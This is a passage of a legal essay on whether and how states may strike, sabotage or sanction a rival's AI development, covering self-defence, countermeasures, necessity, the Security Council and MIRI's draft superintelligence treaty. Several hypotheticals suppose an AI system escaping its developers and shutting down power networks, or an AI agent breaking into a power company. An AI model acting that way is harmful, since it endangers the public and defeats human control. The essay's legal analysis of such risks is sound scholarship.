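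Amazon provides cloud services to the American military, but Just Security found no public evidence that any armed forces were using these particular data centres. A contract to serve the military from other sites would not make these centres lawful targets. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy operations, but an attacker must establish that role before it fires. If it is in doubt, it must generally treat the building as civilian.

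B's data centre would be a lawful target if Y's army were using it to plan operations or run its weapons. The answer is less clear if B is only training a model that the army might want one day. Planned military use can make a building a target, but speculation about future use is not enough. According to Just Security, a data centre also does not remain a target merely because somebody once trained a military AI there. Once B had moved the finished model elsewhere, destroying the empty training centre might bring no advantage that the law recognises.

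Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel regard such a building as a single military target and do not count damage to the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts this damage, and would require X to weigh it against the military advantage and to consider a more precise method. Under both views, X must consider foreseeable deaths outside the building, such as those in hospitals in Y that depend on B's servers.

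B may also rent its computing power abroad. UNIDIR warns that cloud services spread military work across countries that are not fighting, which could tempt a state to strike far from the battlefield. If B trained its model in a neutral State Z, X would need more than its quarrel with Y to justify using force against Z.

### Three arguments for striking B

Some people who fear superintelligence would object to these rules because they see building it as itself an attack. If B's system will probably kill everyone, they would argue, X should not have to wait until the killing starts. The argument has moral force, but "attack" normally describes what one state does to another, and B is doing research on its own premises.

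Even possessing nuclear weapons is not in itself an attack, and in its 1996 advisory opinion the Court declined to hold that possession alone was an unlawful threat of force. Corn and Jensen similarly find that AI research is very unlikely to be an armed attack, though they had in mind ordinary research, not a machine that its own builders might lose control of. But a runaway machine would make a claim of self-defence harder in one respect, because nobody in Y would intend the harm. In *Oil Platforms* the Court asked whether Iran had aimed particular acts at the United States. If B's engineers caused a catastrophe by mistake, it would be at least doubtful that Y had attacked anyone.

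X would have a much stronger case for self-defence if B's system had already escaped and was shutting down power stations in X, causing deaths. The effects would then resemble those of a military attack, and X would not need to rely on a prediction of harm. X would still have to show either that Y was responsible or that X could act without Y's consent.

Hendrycks and Khoja make an argument that does not depend on an accident. They write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". On that basis, they reply to Rehman and his colleagues at RAND that sabotage would be self-defence, and add that threatening sabotage could be a proportionate way to preserve the balance of power.

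The fear of domination is real, and governments may well act on it, but the legal argument has several gaps. "Act of war" is an old phrase that does not appear in the Charter, and calling something an act of war does not make it an armed attack. States have no legal right to a balance of power. The law allows one state to become far stronger than another, and the Court's refusal in the Uganda case to extend Article 51 to perceived security interests seems to cover this situation. Hendrycks and Khoja also defend sabotage as a response to a rival bidding for complete power, but that requires someone to judge what the rival wants. B may want to sell software, and if progress alone proved a hostile purpose, A's progress would prove one too.

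Hendrycks and Khoja would have their best legal case if Y also announced that it would use B's system to disarm X, and was about to do so. X could then plausibly claim to face an imminent attack. Y's plan would justify that claim, just as a plan to use bombers would. If Y had no such plan, Hendrycks and Khoja would have to rely on their prediction that norms will change. The reactions to the Iran war suggest that many governments might tolerate a strike on a dangerous project, but they have not yet accepted a legal right to make one.

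X's third argument might be that Y cannot control B's system, so X may destroy it. This argument would rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state that has suffered an armed attack by a private group may use force against the group inside another country if that country will not or cannot stop it. The United States used the doctrine in 2014 to justify attacking Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

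The doctrine is controversial. According to a survey Terranova cites, ten states had explicitly endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Turkey and Israel. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected. Russia was among the ten because it had used the argument in 2002 to justify attacking Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it said operations in Syria needed either Syria's consent or the Security Council's authority. Opponents particularly dislike that the attacking state decides for itself whether its neighbour is unable to act.

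Even supporters of the doctrine require an actual or imminent armed attack by the private group. Y's inability to supervise B is not an armed attack. If B's system has done nothing to X, the doctrine does not apply, even if Y's regulators understand AI poorly.

The doctrine might apply if the system had escaped and was attacking X from B's servers, though it is unsettled whether software can be the attacker. X would first have to ask Y to cut power to the servers. Y would have strong reason to agree, and if it did, X would not need the doctrine. If Y tried to cut the power and failed, X would have the strongest case for using force of any discussed in this section.

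Terranova worries about terrorists who use AI as a weapon from inside poor countries that lack the means to stop them. She would drop "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" test, so that a state could use force only where the host was unwilling to act. That would protect weak states from powerful ones that judge them incompetent. Her concern is sensible, because a dominant developer's state may be better at controlling AI than all others and could call almost any of them unable. But her rule would also forbid X from using force to stop a runaway system that Y was trying but failing to contain, and in that case even Y might prefer the original test.

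### If the attacker is mistaken

Suppose X strikes and then learns that the report was false. B was building a customer-service model, and the supposed automated research was a few engineers running ordinary tests.

Lawyers have written little about honest mistakes in self-defence. On the strict view, Article 51 requires an armed attack, so a state that uses force because it wrongly believes it has been attacked has broken the law, however careful it was. The Court's statement in *Oil Platforms* that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" supports this view. Others would accept a mistake that was honest and reasonable on the information available at the time, and the *Tallinn Manual* takes this approach.

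The usual example is Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship in the Persian Gulf shot down in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

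The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts a narrow excuse for defensive reactions made with no time to think. The ship's crew had a few minutes, but X had up to three months to check the report, so it would probably fail even this lenient test. A report that would be wrong about two times in three, like the one in the false-alarm example, is also a poor basis for reasonably believing that B was close.

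Even if the report were accurate, X would be mistaken in thinking that B's progress justified an attack. That is a mistake about the law, which does not excuse a state.

A more careful government can make the same kind of error about a building. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan because it believed the plant was connected to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. Later investigations cast serious doubt on this. Sudan asked for a UN inquiry and did not get one, and American courts dismissed a lawsuit by the factory's owners. B could likewise have good evidence of its innocence when nobody is obliged to hear it.

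Y would have to decide how to respond during the strike. If X's strike was unlawful, it was almost certainly an armed attack, and Y could defend itself. But a state may not claim self-defence against lawful self-defence, so if a reasonable mistake made X's strike lawful, Y would have no right to use force against an attacker that had confused it with someone else. It makes more sense to treat the mistake, at most, as an excuse that reduces X's responsibility and leaves Y's rights intact. X might still owe compensation.

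Y's right to self-defence would have limits too. Y could shoot down the missiles and attack the bases launching them. If X's strike was clearly over and no more were coming, a revenge attack would be an armed reprisal, which the law forbids. Iravani (2025), in *Irans letter to UN Security Council on right of self-defense*, claimed that Iran's response to Israel was proportionate and had hit only military targets and related infrastructure, but Iranian missiles also damaged homes and a hospital. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that Iran's counterattacks were unlawful reprisals because Iran could not reasonably expect them to make it safer.

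That seems too strict while the other side is still bombing, since hitting its airfields may reduce the next wave of attacks. It is more persuasive when applied to Iran's missile strike on an American base in Qatar on 23 June 2025, which came a day after the American raid and with advance warning to Qatar. Iran International's *Iran tells UN its strike on US base in Qatar was defensive* (2025) reports that Iran also relied on Article 51 for that strike.

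Y might most want to destroy A's data centre, since A's lead caused the dispute. It could not lawfully do so merely to retaliate or slow A down. If X's air force was using A's model on those servers to choose targets in Y, the data centre could become a lawful target, subject to the same limits on harm to civilians.

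## Who may respond to a dangerous project without using force

X has almost no right to bomb B's data centre, so it might prefer to corrupt the training run. If the sabotage breaks no rule, X does not need to justify it. If it breaches Y's sovereignty or the rule of non-intervention, X could defend it as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state takes, without using force, to press the wrongdoer to comply with the law. X could also plead necessity, which excuses a breach that was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril.

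X may take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid, whether or not Y has done anything wrong. Lawyers call these steps retorsion.

### Which states may complain

Any government may criticise another's AI policy. The International Law Commission's (2007) commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility distinguishes such criticism from formal steps, such as presenting a claim, suing or taking countermeasures, for which a state needs standing.

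Article 42 gives the fullest rights to an "injured" state. A state is injured if the wrongdoer broke a duty owed to it individually, for example under a treaty between the two. If the wrongdoer owed the same duty to many states, one of them is injured only if the breach affects it in a way that sets it apart from the others, or if the breach undermines the bargain for all of them. For example, if pollution of the high seas ruins a country's beaches, that country is injured. A breach of a disarmament treaty injures every other member, because each disarms on condition that the others do.

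Article 48 lets a state that is not itself injured complain when the duty protects a shared interest of a group it belongs to, or is owed to the international community as a whole. The second category comes from the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, in which the International Court of Justice said that all states have a legal interest in certain duties, and gave the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples. An uninjured state can demand that the wrongdoer stop, promise not to repeat the act and make amends to the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. When Germany turned the steamship *Wimbledon* away from the Kiel Canal in 1921, France won damages for its national's loss, while Japan, which had no stake in the voyage, asked only for a declaration that Germany had broken the law.

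If X breaches Y's sovereignty by corrupting B's training run, Y is the injured state, because X owes the duty to respect that sovereignty to Y in particular. A third country whose hospitals had planned to use B's model would also lose something, but X had no duty to that country to let B finish. X, likewise, cannot complain about B's project merely because it fears the project. It must identify a duty that Y has broken and show that Y owed that duty to X or to all states.

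### What a countermeasure must satisfy

Suppose for the moment that Y has broken a duty to X. Articles 49 to 53 would let X suspend one of its own obligations to Y in response, under these conditions:

- X must aim to make Y stop the wrong or repair it, and may not simply punish Y.
- X must direct the measure at Y, not at a third country.
- X may not use or threaten force, or violate fundamental human rights.
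- X must first call on Y to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate. If the matter is urgent, X may skip the announcement and the offer.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury.
- X must choose a measure it can reverse, as far as possible, and end it once Y complies.

Two disputes show how tribunals judge proportionality. In the 1970s France would not let the airline Pan Am move passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris, and the United States moved to bar Air France from Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal held in 1978 that the American measure was not clearly disproportionate. Both countries' measures concerned air services between them, and the Commission thinks a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate when it is closely related to the original breach. In the second dispute, Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia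 responded by diverting most of the river onto its own territory. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the Court held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

Secretly corrupting a training run fits these conditions poorly. If X warns Y, B can protect its data and save a clean copy. If X stays silent, it cannot use the sabotage to pressure Y to comply. Britain denies that a state must always give notice before a countermeasure in cyberspace. Giving notice makes little sense when a state is disabling a server that is attacking it, but corrupting B's run would not stop an attack already under way. X could return the original data afterwards, but B would still have lost three months. Temporarily blocking B's network connection would be easier to reverse.

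A state that takes countermeasures also bears the risk of being wrong about whether the other state broke a duty. If Y had not broken one, X's sabotage would itself be a breach, and Y could take countermeasures against X.

### Whether Y has done anything wrong

X's main obstacle is that no rule forbids Y from letting B build the system. Corn and Jensen found the same obstacle in China's case in their Lieber Institute piece. X may be right that the project is dangerous, but countermeasures are allowed only in response to a breach of law, and an extremely dangerous project can still be lawful.

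X might say that Y has failed to prevent serious harm across its borders. The Commission's separate articles on hazardous activities, also from 2001, count a low probability of disastrous harm among the risks that states should guard against, which describes many people's fear of superintelligence quite well. However, those articles are not a treaty, and they concern harm through physical consequences, such as fumes or floods. In addition, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, and B's system has not yet harmed anyone.

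Y might break a procedural duty much earlier. In 2015 the Court held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road it built along its border with Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. If courts extended this duty to AI, Y might commit a wrong by letting B train its system without a study of the risks to other countries. X could then press Y to carry out the study, but destroying months of B's work would be out of proportion to a missing assessment. Y could also ask to see X's assessment of A.

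X would have a better case if one of B's systems had already caused trouble abroad. Suppose B is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a power company in X. X tells Y, and Y does nothing. Y may then have failed in its duty of due diligence towards X, although B's location in Y does not by itself make Y responsible for the agent. X could demand that Y stop the agent and, if Y refused, disable the agent's server. X would find this harder to justify if it had denied, as Britain and the United States have, that the duty is binding in cyberspace.

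Even this would not entitle X to ruin B's next model. Once Y had shut down the agent, X could still ask for compensation and, if necessary, guarantees that it would not happen again. The International Law Commission gives an example from the 1960s, when repeated demonstrations at the American embassy in Moscow led President Johnson to insist on proper protection. He said that regrets and compensation were no substitute for that protection. X might similarly insist that B test its agents on isolated computers. Demanding that Y give up the whole technology would go far beyond the wrong Y had committed.

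The requirement of a prior wrong also hurts states that want to keep their own freedom to hack. Kurosaki considers AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. In an April 2023 trial, the partners connected their drones and retrained AI models while the drones were flying. If an adversary poisoned the data behind such a system, Britain would have no clear basis for calling this a breach of sovereignty, and so no clear basis for countermeasures. X would be in the same position if it had defended its own sabotage as lawful.

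### Whether other states may take countermeasures

Lawyers often confuse two kinds of countermeasure by uninjured states. In the first, a state responds because the wrongdoer broke a duty owed to the whole international community, as Russia did by invading Ukraine. In the second, a state responds because the injured state asked for help, whatever duty the wrongdoer broke.

The Commission's 2000 draft would have allowed some countermeasures by states that were not injured, but many governments objected. Some feared that powerful states would abuse such a vague power, while others feared it would compete with the Security Council. The Commission found state practice on the subject "limited and rather embryonic". It therefore settled for Article 54, which leaves uninjured states free to take "lawful measures" but does not specify whether these include countermeasures.

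Estonia reopened the question for cyberspace in May 2019, when President Kersti Kaljulaid argued that a state "not directly injured" by a cyber operation could take countermeasures to help the victim (ERR News, *President Kaljulaid at CyCon 2019*, 2019). France rejected collective countermeasures four months later. Schmitt and Watts (2021) call the French view the "bilateral" approach and criticise its shortcomings.

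Delerue found in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* that by June 2025, 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace and 11 of them had addressed this question.

| Position on countermeasures by states that are not injured | States |
|---|---|
| Lawful when the duty protects the international community | Poland (2022), Austria (2024), Colombia (2025) |
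| Lawful in that case, and also in support of an injured state | Ireland and Costa Rica (2023) |
| Lawful as a collective response | Estonia (2021, going further than in 2019) |
| Open to the idea, or unclear | New Zealand (2020), Britain (2022), Denmark (2023) |
| Not lawful at present | France (2019), Canada (2022) |

Ireland's position is less certain than the table suggests, because its statement does not distinguish between the two kinds. The other 22 states did not address the question, and neither did the African Union or the European Union in their common positions.

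States' behaviour outside cyberspace is hard to interpret. Many governments that were not under attack froze Russian assets and restricted trade after the invasion of Ukraine. An Italian regional court described the EU's measures as "real countermeasures", but most of the governments did not use that term. Some think that freezing a foreign state's assets breaks no rule, in which case it needs no legal excuse. Chatham House, a London think tank, concludes that there is not yet enough evidence of a right to take countermeasures in the general interest, though it thinks the law is moving that way. It finds no separate right to take them at the injured state's request. Russia, China, Iran and Brazil are among the states that still object even to countermeasures in the general interest.

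The International Court of Justice came closest to answering this question in *Nicaragua*. It held that Nicaragua's alleged support for rebels could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by the victims (El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica), not by the United States. Delerue notes that the ruling is less decisive than it looks, because the American measures included force. James Crawford, who led the Commission's final work on the Articles, thought the Court might have decided differently if the victims had asked for help.

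None of these views would justify X in corrupting B's run today, because every one of them still requires Y to have wronged somebody.

### When the strongest state offers to help

Suppose B's agent shuts down hospitals in State W, a small country with few computer experts, and Y refuses to stop it. W has a right to take countermeasures but no means of getting into B's network. New Zealand and Ireland had this kind of imbalance in mind when they considered letting other states help.

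X could easily act on W's behalf, but X also wants to stop A's main competitor. In its commentary, the International Law Commission warns that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states increases this risk. Crawford associated collective countermeasures in particular with "gunboat diplomacy". If W relies on X for chips or military protection, W may find it hard to refuse X's offer, or may make a request that X has drafted.

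If the law allowed X to act for W, W's injury would set the limits on what X could do. X could disable the agent that was attacking the hospitals, but would have to stop once Y had ended the attack and paid for the damage. X's own fear of what B would build next would not justify corrupting B's training run. W might be unable to tell what X was doing inside B's network, so its consent would be a weak safeguard.

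X can help with less risk by supporting a countermeasure that W carries out itself. According to Chatham House, a state may lawfully supply money, training, equipment or intelligence if doing so breaks none of its own obligations to the wrongdoer and it does not knowingly help with an unlawful response. X could tell W where B's servers are and train W's staff to disable one, leaving the decision to W. The distinction between supporting a countermeasure and carrying it out becomes rather weak if X builds the tool and chooses the target, and an official in W only activates it.

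A right to act on behalf of others could also be used against X. If X corrupted B's run and Y was too weak to respond, Y could ask another great power to take countermeasures against X. A dominant state would therefore have to accept that its rivals might use the right too, perhaps against A's data centres.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity suits X better in one respect, because it does not require Y to have done anything wrong. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and began polluting the coast. Britain tried other remedies, then bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no country protested. Britain gave no legal justification, but the International Law Commission treats the episode as an example of necessity.

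The Court set out the modern test for necessity in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. Hungary said it had abandoned the dams because they threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that necessity can excuse a breach but rejected Hungary's plea. It held that a state must meet all the conditions now in Article 25 and is not the sole judge of whether it has met them.

An essential interest must face a grave and imminent peril. The survival of X's population is clearly an essential interest, but X must establish the peril objectively, and a mere possibility is not enough. The Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. The Commission adds that some scientific uncertainty does not defeat the plea if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

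X's evidence falls well short of this. In the earlier false-alarm example, the report that B was close had only a 32 per cent chance of being true. If such a system had an even chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance would be 16 per cent. A government could reasonably be terrified of that risk, but it could not call the catastrophe certain. Article 25 protects states from neighbours who act on fears like this, so a state may have to tolerate a risk that no sensible person would choose to run.

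Breaking the obligation must also be the only way to protect the interest. X cannot plead necessity if lawful alternatives exist, even if they cost more or are less convenient. Hungary's plea failed this test because it had alternatives, such as purifying the river water. X still has three months to try the same peaceful steps that it would have to try before using force. X would also have to explain how corrupting the run would avert the danger if B could restart from a clean copy.

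X also may not seriously harm an essential interest of Y or of the international community. The interest that X protects must outweigh the other interests on a reasonable assessment, not just in X's opinion. Making a training run fail might pass this test if Y lost only money and time. Planting a hidden flaw would be much harder to defend because it could endanger users in other countries.

Finally, X must not have contributed substantially to the danger, whether by act or omission. Hungary had agreed to the dams in 1977 and had asked to speed up the work only a few months before suspending it. The Court held that Hungary could not rely on a situation it had helped to bring about.

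A state whose own developers are racing looks like Hungary, because it may have contributed to the danger it complains about. X may have paid for A's data centres, bought its models and declined to limit its training runs, while B hurried for fear of falling behind. X would answer that A is a private company, and that the danger comes from B's carelessness, not from the race. That answer would be fair if B had ignored precautions that A took and would have built the system anyway. It would fail if X's complaint was that nobody can safely build AI that automates its own research, because A is closer to building it than B.

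X would therefore probably fail the last test unless it had first restrained A. If X had halted A's most dangerous training and offered to let Y's inspectors confirm it, X could claim much more credibly that B was now the source of the danger. It would also have shown Y a peaceful way out, which might make sabotage unnecessary.

Necessity would be far more plausible if B's system had escaped and was spreading through power networks, Y had failed to stop it, and X could disable it remotely without hurting anyone. That would resemble the *Torrey Canyon*, where the damage had begun and milder measures had failed. Even then, the excuse would last only as long as the danger, and X might have to compensate Y. Hungary accepted that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner.

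### Why a company must go through its government

If B's agent broke into Company A instead of a power company, A would be the victim and might be better at stopping the agent than any government. A still could not take countermeasures, because the doctrine excuses only a state's breach of an obligation to another state. A's engineers would be breaking computer-crime law, and a wrong by Y would not give them a defence in a criminal court. For the same reason, A could not invoke Article 25.

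Daugirdas argues in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that private power does not displace governments, even if a company able to stop every rival would be more powerful than most states. By one estimate she cites, 56 per cent of international organisations gave private actors some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 per cent did two decades later. But private actors gain access only when states admit them, and states can change their minds. She points out that the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration disliked the limits Anthropic had placed on the use of its AI.

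A can ask X to take up its case through diplomatic protection, in which a government makes a claim against another state for an injury to one of its nationals. *Barcelona Traction* concerned a Canadian company that operated in Spain and had mostly Belgian shareholders. The Court held that Belgium could not claim for the shareholders' losses, because the rights belonged to the company and Canada was the state entitled to protect it. Under the International Law Commission's later draft articles on diplomatic protection, the country in which a company is incorporated is likewise normally the one entitled to protect it. A's foreign investors therefore could not usually get their own governments to sue Y.

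A would normally have to try Y's courts first, unless they offered no realistic remedy. X could then still settle for less than A wanted or decline to help, perhaps because it was negotiating a trade agreement with Y. If X corrupted B's training run, B would depend on Y in much the same way, although Y could also complain directly about the breach of its own sovereignty.

In the meantime, A can secure its network, preserve the evidence and give X its analysis of the attack. X may then demand that Y stop the agent. If the conditions for a countermeasure are met, X may take one, if necessary with A's engineers acting on X's instructions.

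## Enforcement by treaty or Security Council among unequal states

If the UN Security Council authorised X to stop B, X would not have to prove that Y had broken any rule. If Y had agreed in a treaty that other states could stop such projects, X might not need the Council's authorisation. Either way, X would no longer be acting purely on its own decision. But the strongest states have a much larger say than the rest in the Council, and they would also have one under the most detailed treaty drafted so far.

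### What the Security Council may order

*Chapter VII* of the UN Charter sets out the Security Council's enforcement powers. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace and decides what to do about it. Such a threat need not involve an invasion or even a breach of law. In September 2014 the Council called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although the epidemic was not the result of any government's wrongdoing. The Council could take the same view of an AI system that might escape its developers' control.

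The Council could start by asking Y to pause B's training while it examined the evidence, because Article 40 allows provisional measures. Under Article 41 it could order every UN member to stop selling chips to B and to cut B's data links. That would bind third-country chip makers, which X has trouble controlling on its own. If these steps were inadequate, Article 42 would let the Council authorise force. The Council has no army, so it relies on willing states, as it did when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

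The Council has also made rules about dangerous technology. In 1991 it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and admit inspectors. In 2004 it required all states, including those that had never joined the relevant treaties, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. Some governments complained that 15 states were legislating for the whole world. The Council could use the same method to limit how powerful the models trained by Y's companies may be.

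### Whom the veto protects

A Security Council enforcement decision needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. Under the UN Charter, a state must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for peacefully settling a dispute to which that state is a party. This rule does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII, so the United States or China could veto sanctions against one of its own developers.

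These two countries have the most capable models, so the Council cannot restrain either of the states most likely to lead. It could act against B only if Y had no veto and no permanent member wanted to protect it. Permanent members often protect their friends, as the United States has done for Israel and Russia for Syria. A veto can also end monitoring that the Council set up. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which Western governments had accused of supplying Russia with weapons.

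When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend collective action but cannot order it. Since 2022 the Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. X might gain political support in the Assembly, but most lawyers doubt that a recommendation could make an unlawful strike lawful.

The veto prevents the Security Council from adopting a resolution to bomb data centres in China or the United States. This is probably good, because such a resolution would be a decision to start a war between nuclear powers. But the veto also means that the Council can stop only the projects of fairly weak or isolated states.

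### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first published the draft in November 2025, and they admit that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

Members would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which model could do that, so the limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses in training.

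| Training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would start well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Members would also ban or supervise research that makes training much more efficient, because otherwise developers could build stronger models within the same limits.

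To make cheating difficult, members would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would not be much use. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check how operators used them. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Members would also interview AI researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

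MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an Executive Council that would govern the agreement, "initially and perhaps ultimately consisting of the U.S. and China". The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a surprise inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the agreement's technical staff collect.

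### Who may attack under Article XII

Article XII of the draft deals with "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Any member may decide to take one without asking the Council first, but it needs "credible evidence" that a state or private group is trying to develop superintelligence, or imminently intends to. The target may be in a member state, a state that never joined or one that has left.

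The evidence could be thin because the draft's definitions require members to assume that any developer training a model above the limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. X would not need to show what B wanted or what its system could do. If B were training a customer-service model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, X could treat it as an attempt to build a machine that might destroy humanity.

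Article XII also restricts enforcement by members. Except in an emergency, a member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Any action it then takes must be necessary and proportionate, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The member must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It must also minimise harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as a provocation.

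The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and could punish an unjustified attack by calling for sanctions or requiring the attacker to give up AI hardware. But if the Council needs consensus to find against an attacker, as its general voting rule suggests, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The two could still agree to condemn an attack by Japan or France, so the review would restrain every member except the two most able to attack.

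Scher and colleagues say they made these powers explicit because a clear threat deters better and because writing the powers down lets them add safeguards. Their argument is reasonable, and Article XII is far more restrained than an open-ended threat of sabotage under MAIM. Without the safeguards, states that feared superintelligence might attack anyway.

A version of the treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give other members much more control than the MIRI draft would. Its drafters write in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they are "not well-versed in international law". The powers in the book site's *Article XII* are almost identical to those in the MIRI draft. The two versions differ mainly in who judges the use of these powers, and most of these differences come from the site's *Article III*.

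| | Version on the book's site | MIRI's later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Other members | One vote each in a yearly conference | May make requests and recommendations |
| Amendments | Any member can block them | The Council adopts them |
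| Review of an attack | Council majority, with a report to all members | Council only |

In the earlier version, the permanent members have seats but no veto, so a majority could condemn an American or Chinese attack. The later draft is probably more attractive to the American and Chinese governments, and Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can adapt the rules faster. But it would also let the two governments rewrite other countries' duties. A country that disliked the new rules could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and handing over or disabling its larger groups of chips.

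### States that never signed

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. If Y never joined MIRI's agreement, it would have no duty to keep B below 10²⁴ operations, and X and the other members could not authorise one another to attack Y.

Members could still refuse to sell Y chips, deny visas to B's staff and watch B's data centre from space, because these steps do not usually need Y's consent. MIRI points out that the agreement does not oblige members to enforce the ban on outsiders. They promise only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members. This promise limits what members owe one another but gives them no right to use force against Y.

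Scher and colleagues look for that right in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly. But even the broader test of imminence requires that somebody has decided to attack. In the draft's Article XII, "imminently" refers to starting AI development. If B planned to begin a large training run next week, it would meet the draft's test even if nobody in Y intended to attack anyone. The members cannot agree among themselves to widen Article 51 for the rest of the UN.

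Scher and colleagues also cite attacks on weapons programmes as precedents, including Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes carry out such attacks, but not that they had a right to. The Security Council's powers, which they also cite, are a much better precedent because every UN member accepted them when it joined.

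If nearly every country joined and obeyed the agreement, its limits on training might eventually become customary law and bind outsiders too, although a state that had objected from the start might remain exempt. A right to bomb outsiders would be even harder to establish, since most lawyers think no treaty can override the ban on aggression. Y would keep its right of self-defence, and its allies outside the agreement could help it fight back.

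The legal position is different if Y is a member, because a state can consent to the use of force on its territory. But consent given in advance can be dangerous. In a 1960 treaty, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act with the "sole aim" of restoring its constitutional order. Turkey relied on this treaty when it invaded in 1974 after a coup, and its troops are still in the north of the island. MIRI's draft bans permanent occupation, but the Cyprus treaty also limited what the three states could do.

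Lawyers disagree about whether a state's earlier consent to the use of force still counts if its government objects when force is used. The problem would be more acute with a state that had left MIRI's agreement. On joining, it would have accepted that others could act against it after it left, but leaving would have made its present refusal clear.

The Security Council could solve the problem of outsiders by making the limits binding on every state. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the Council made it compulsory. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile within a year, although investigators later blamed its air force for further chemical attacks. If the United States and China agreed on AI limits and no other permanent member objected, they could lawfully impose those limits on Y through the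 Council, and Y might have no say.

### Equal in law, unequal in power

Sovereign equality often does not protect states from arrangements like this, though Y could object that it should. *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), by the international lawyer Gerry Simpson, explains why. Simpson distinguishes three kinds of equality: equality before the courts, an equal say in making the law, and the equal right of states to exist and choose their own political systems. Great powers have often had a greater say than other states in making the law. Simpson calls this "legalised hegemony" when smaller states recognise the great powers' special rights as part of the legal order. He traces the practice to the Congress of Vienna in 1815, and the Security Council veto is its clearest modern example.

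Nico Krisch argued in *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (2005) that international law makes dominant states' power more stable and acceptable, but also subjects them to rules that treat other states as their equals, so they try to reshape it or rely on their domestic law instead. MIRI's two-member Council would be an example of reshaping international law. American controls on chips made abroad are closer to relying on domestic law, because the foreign states involved have no vote on them.

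Defenders of great-power privilege argue that only strong states can enforce anything. In the 1930s the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia, but the sanctions left out oil, and the United States was not a League member. At the 1945 San Francisco conference that created the UN, Australia led smaller states in opposing a broad veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show them that there would be no Charter without a veto. The smaller states accepted the veto, though Latin American governments secured the wording on collective self-defence that became part of Article 51.

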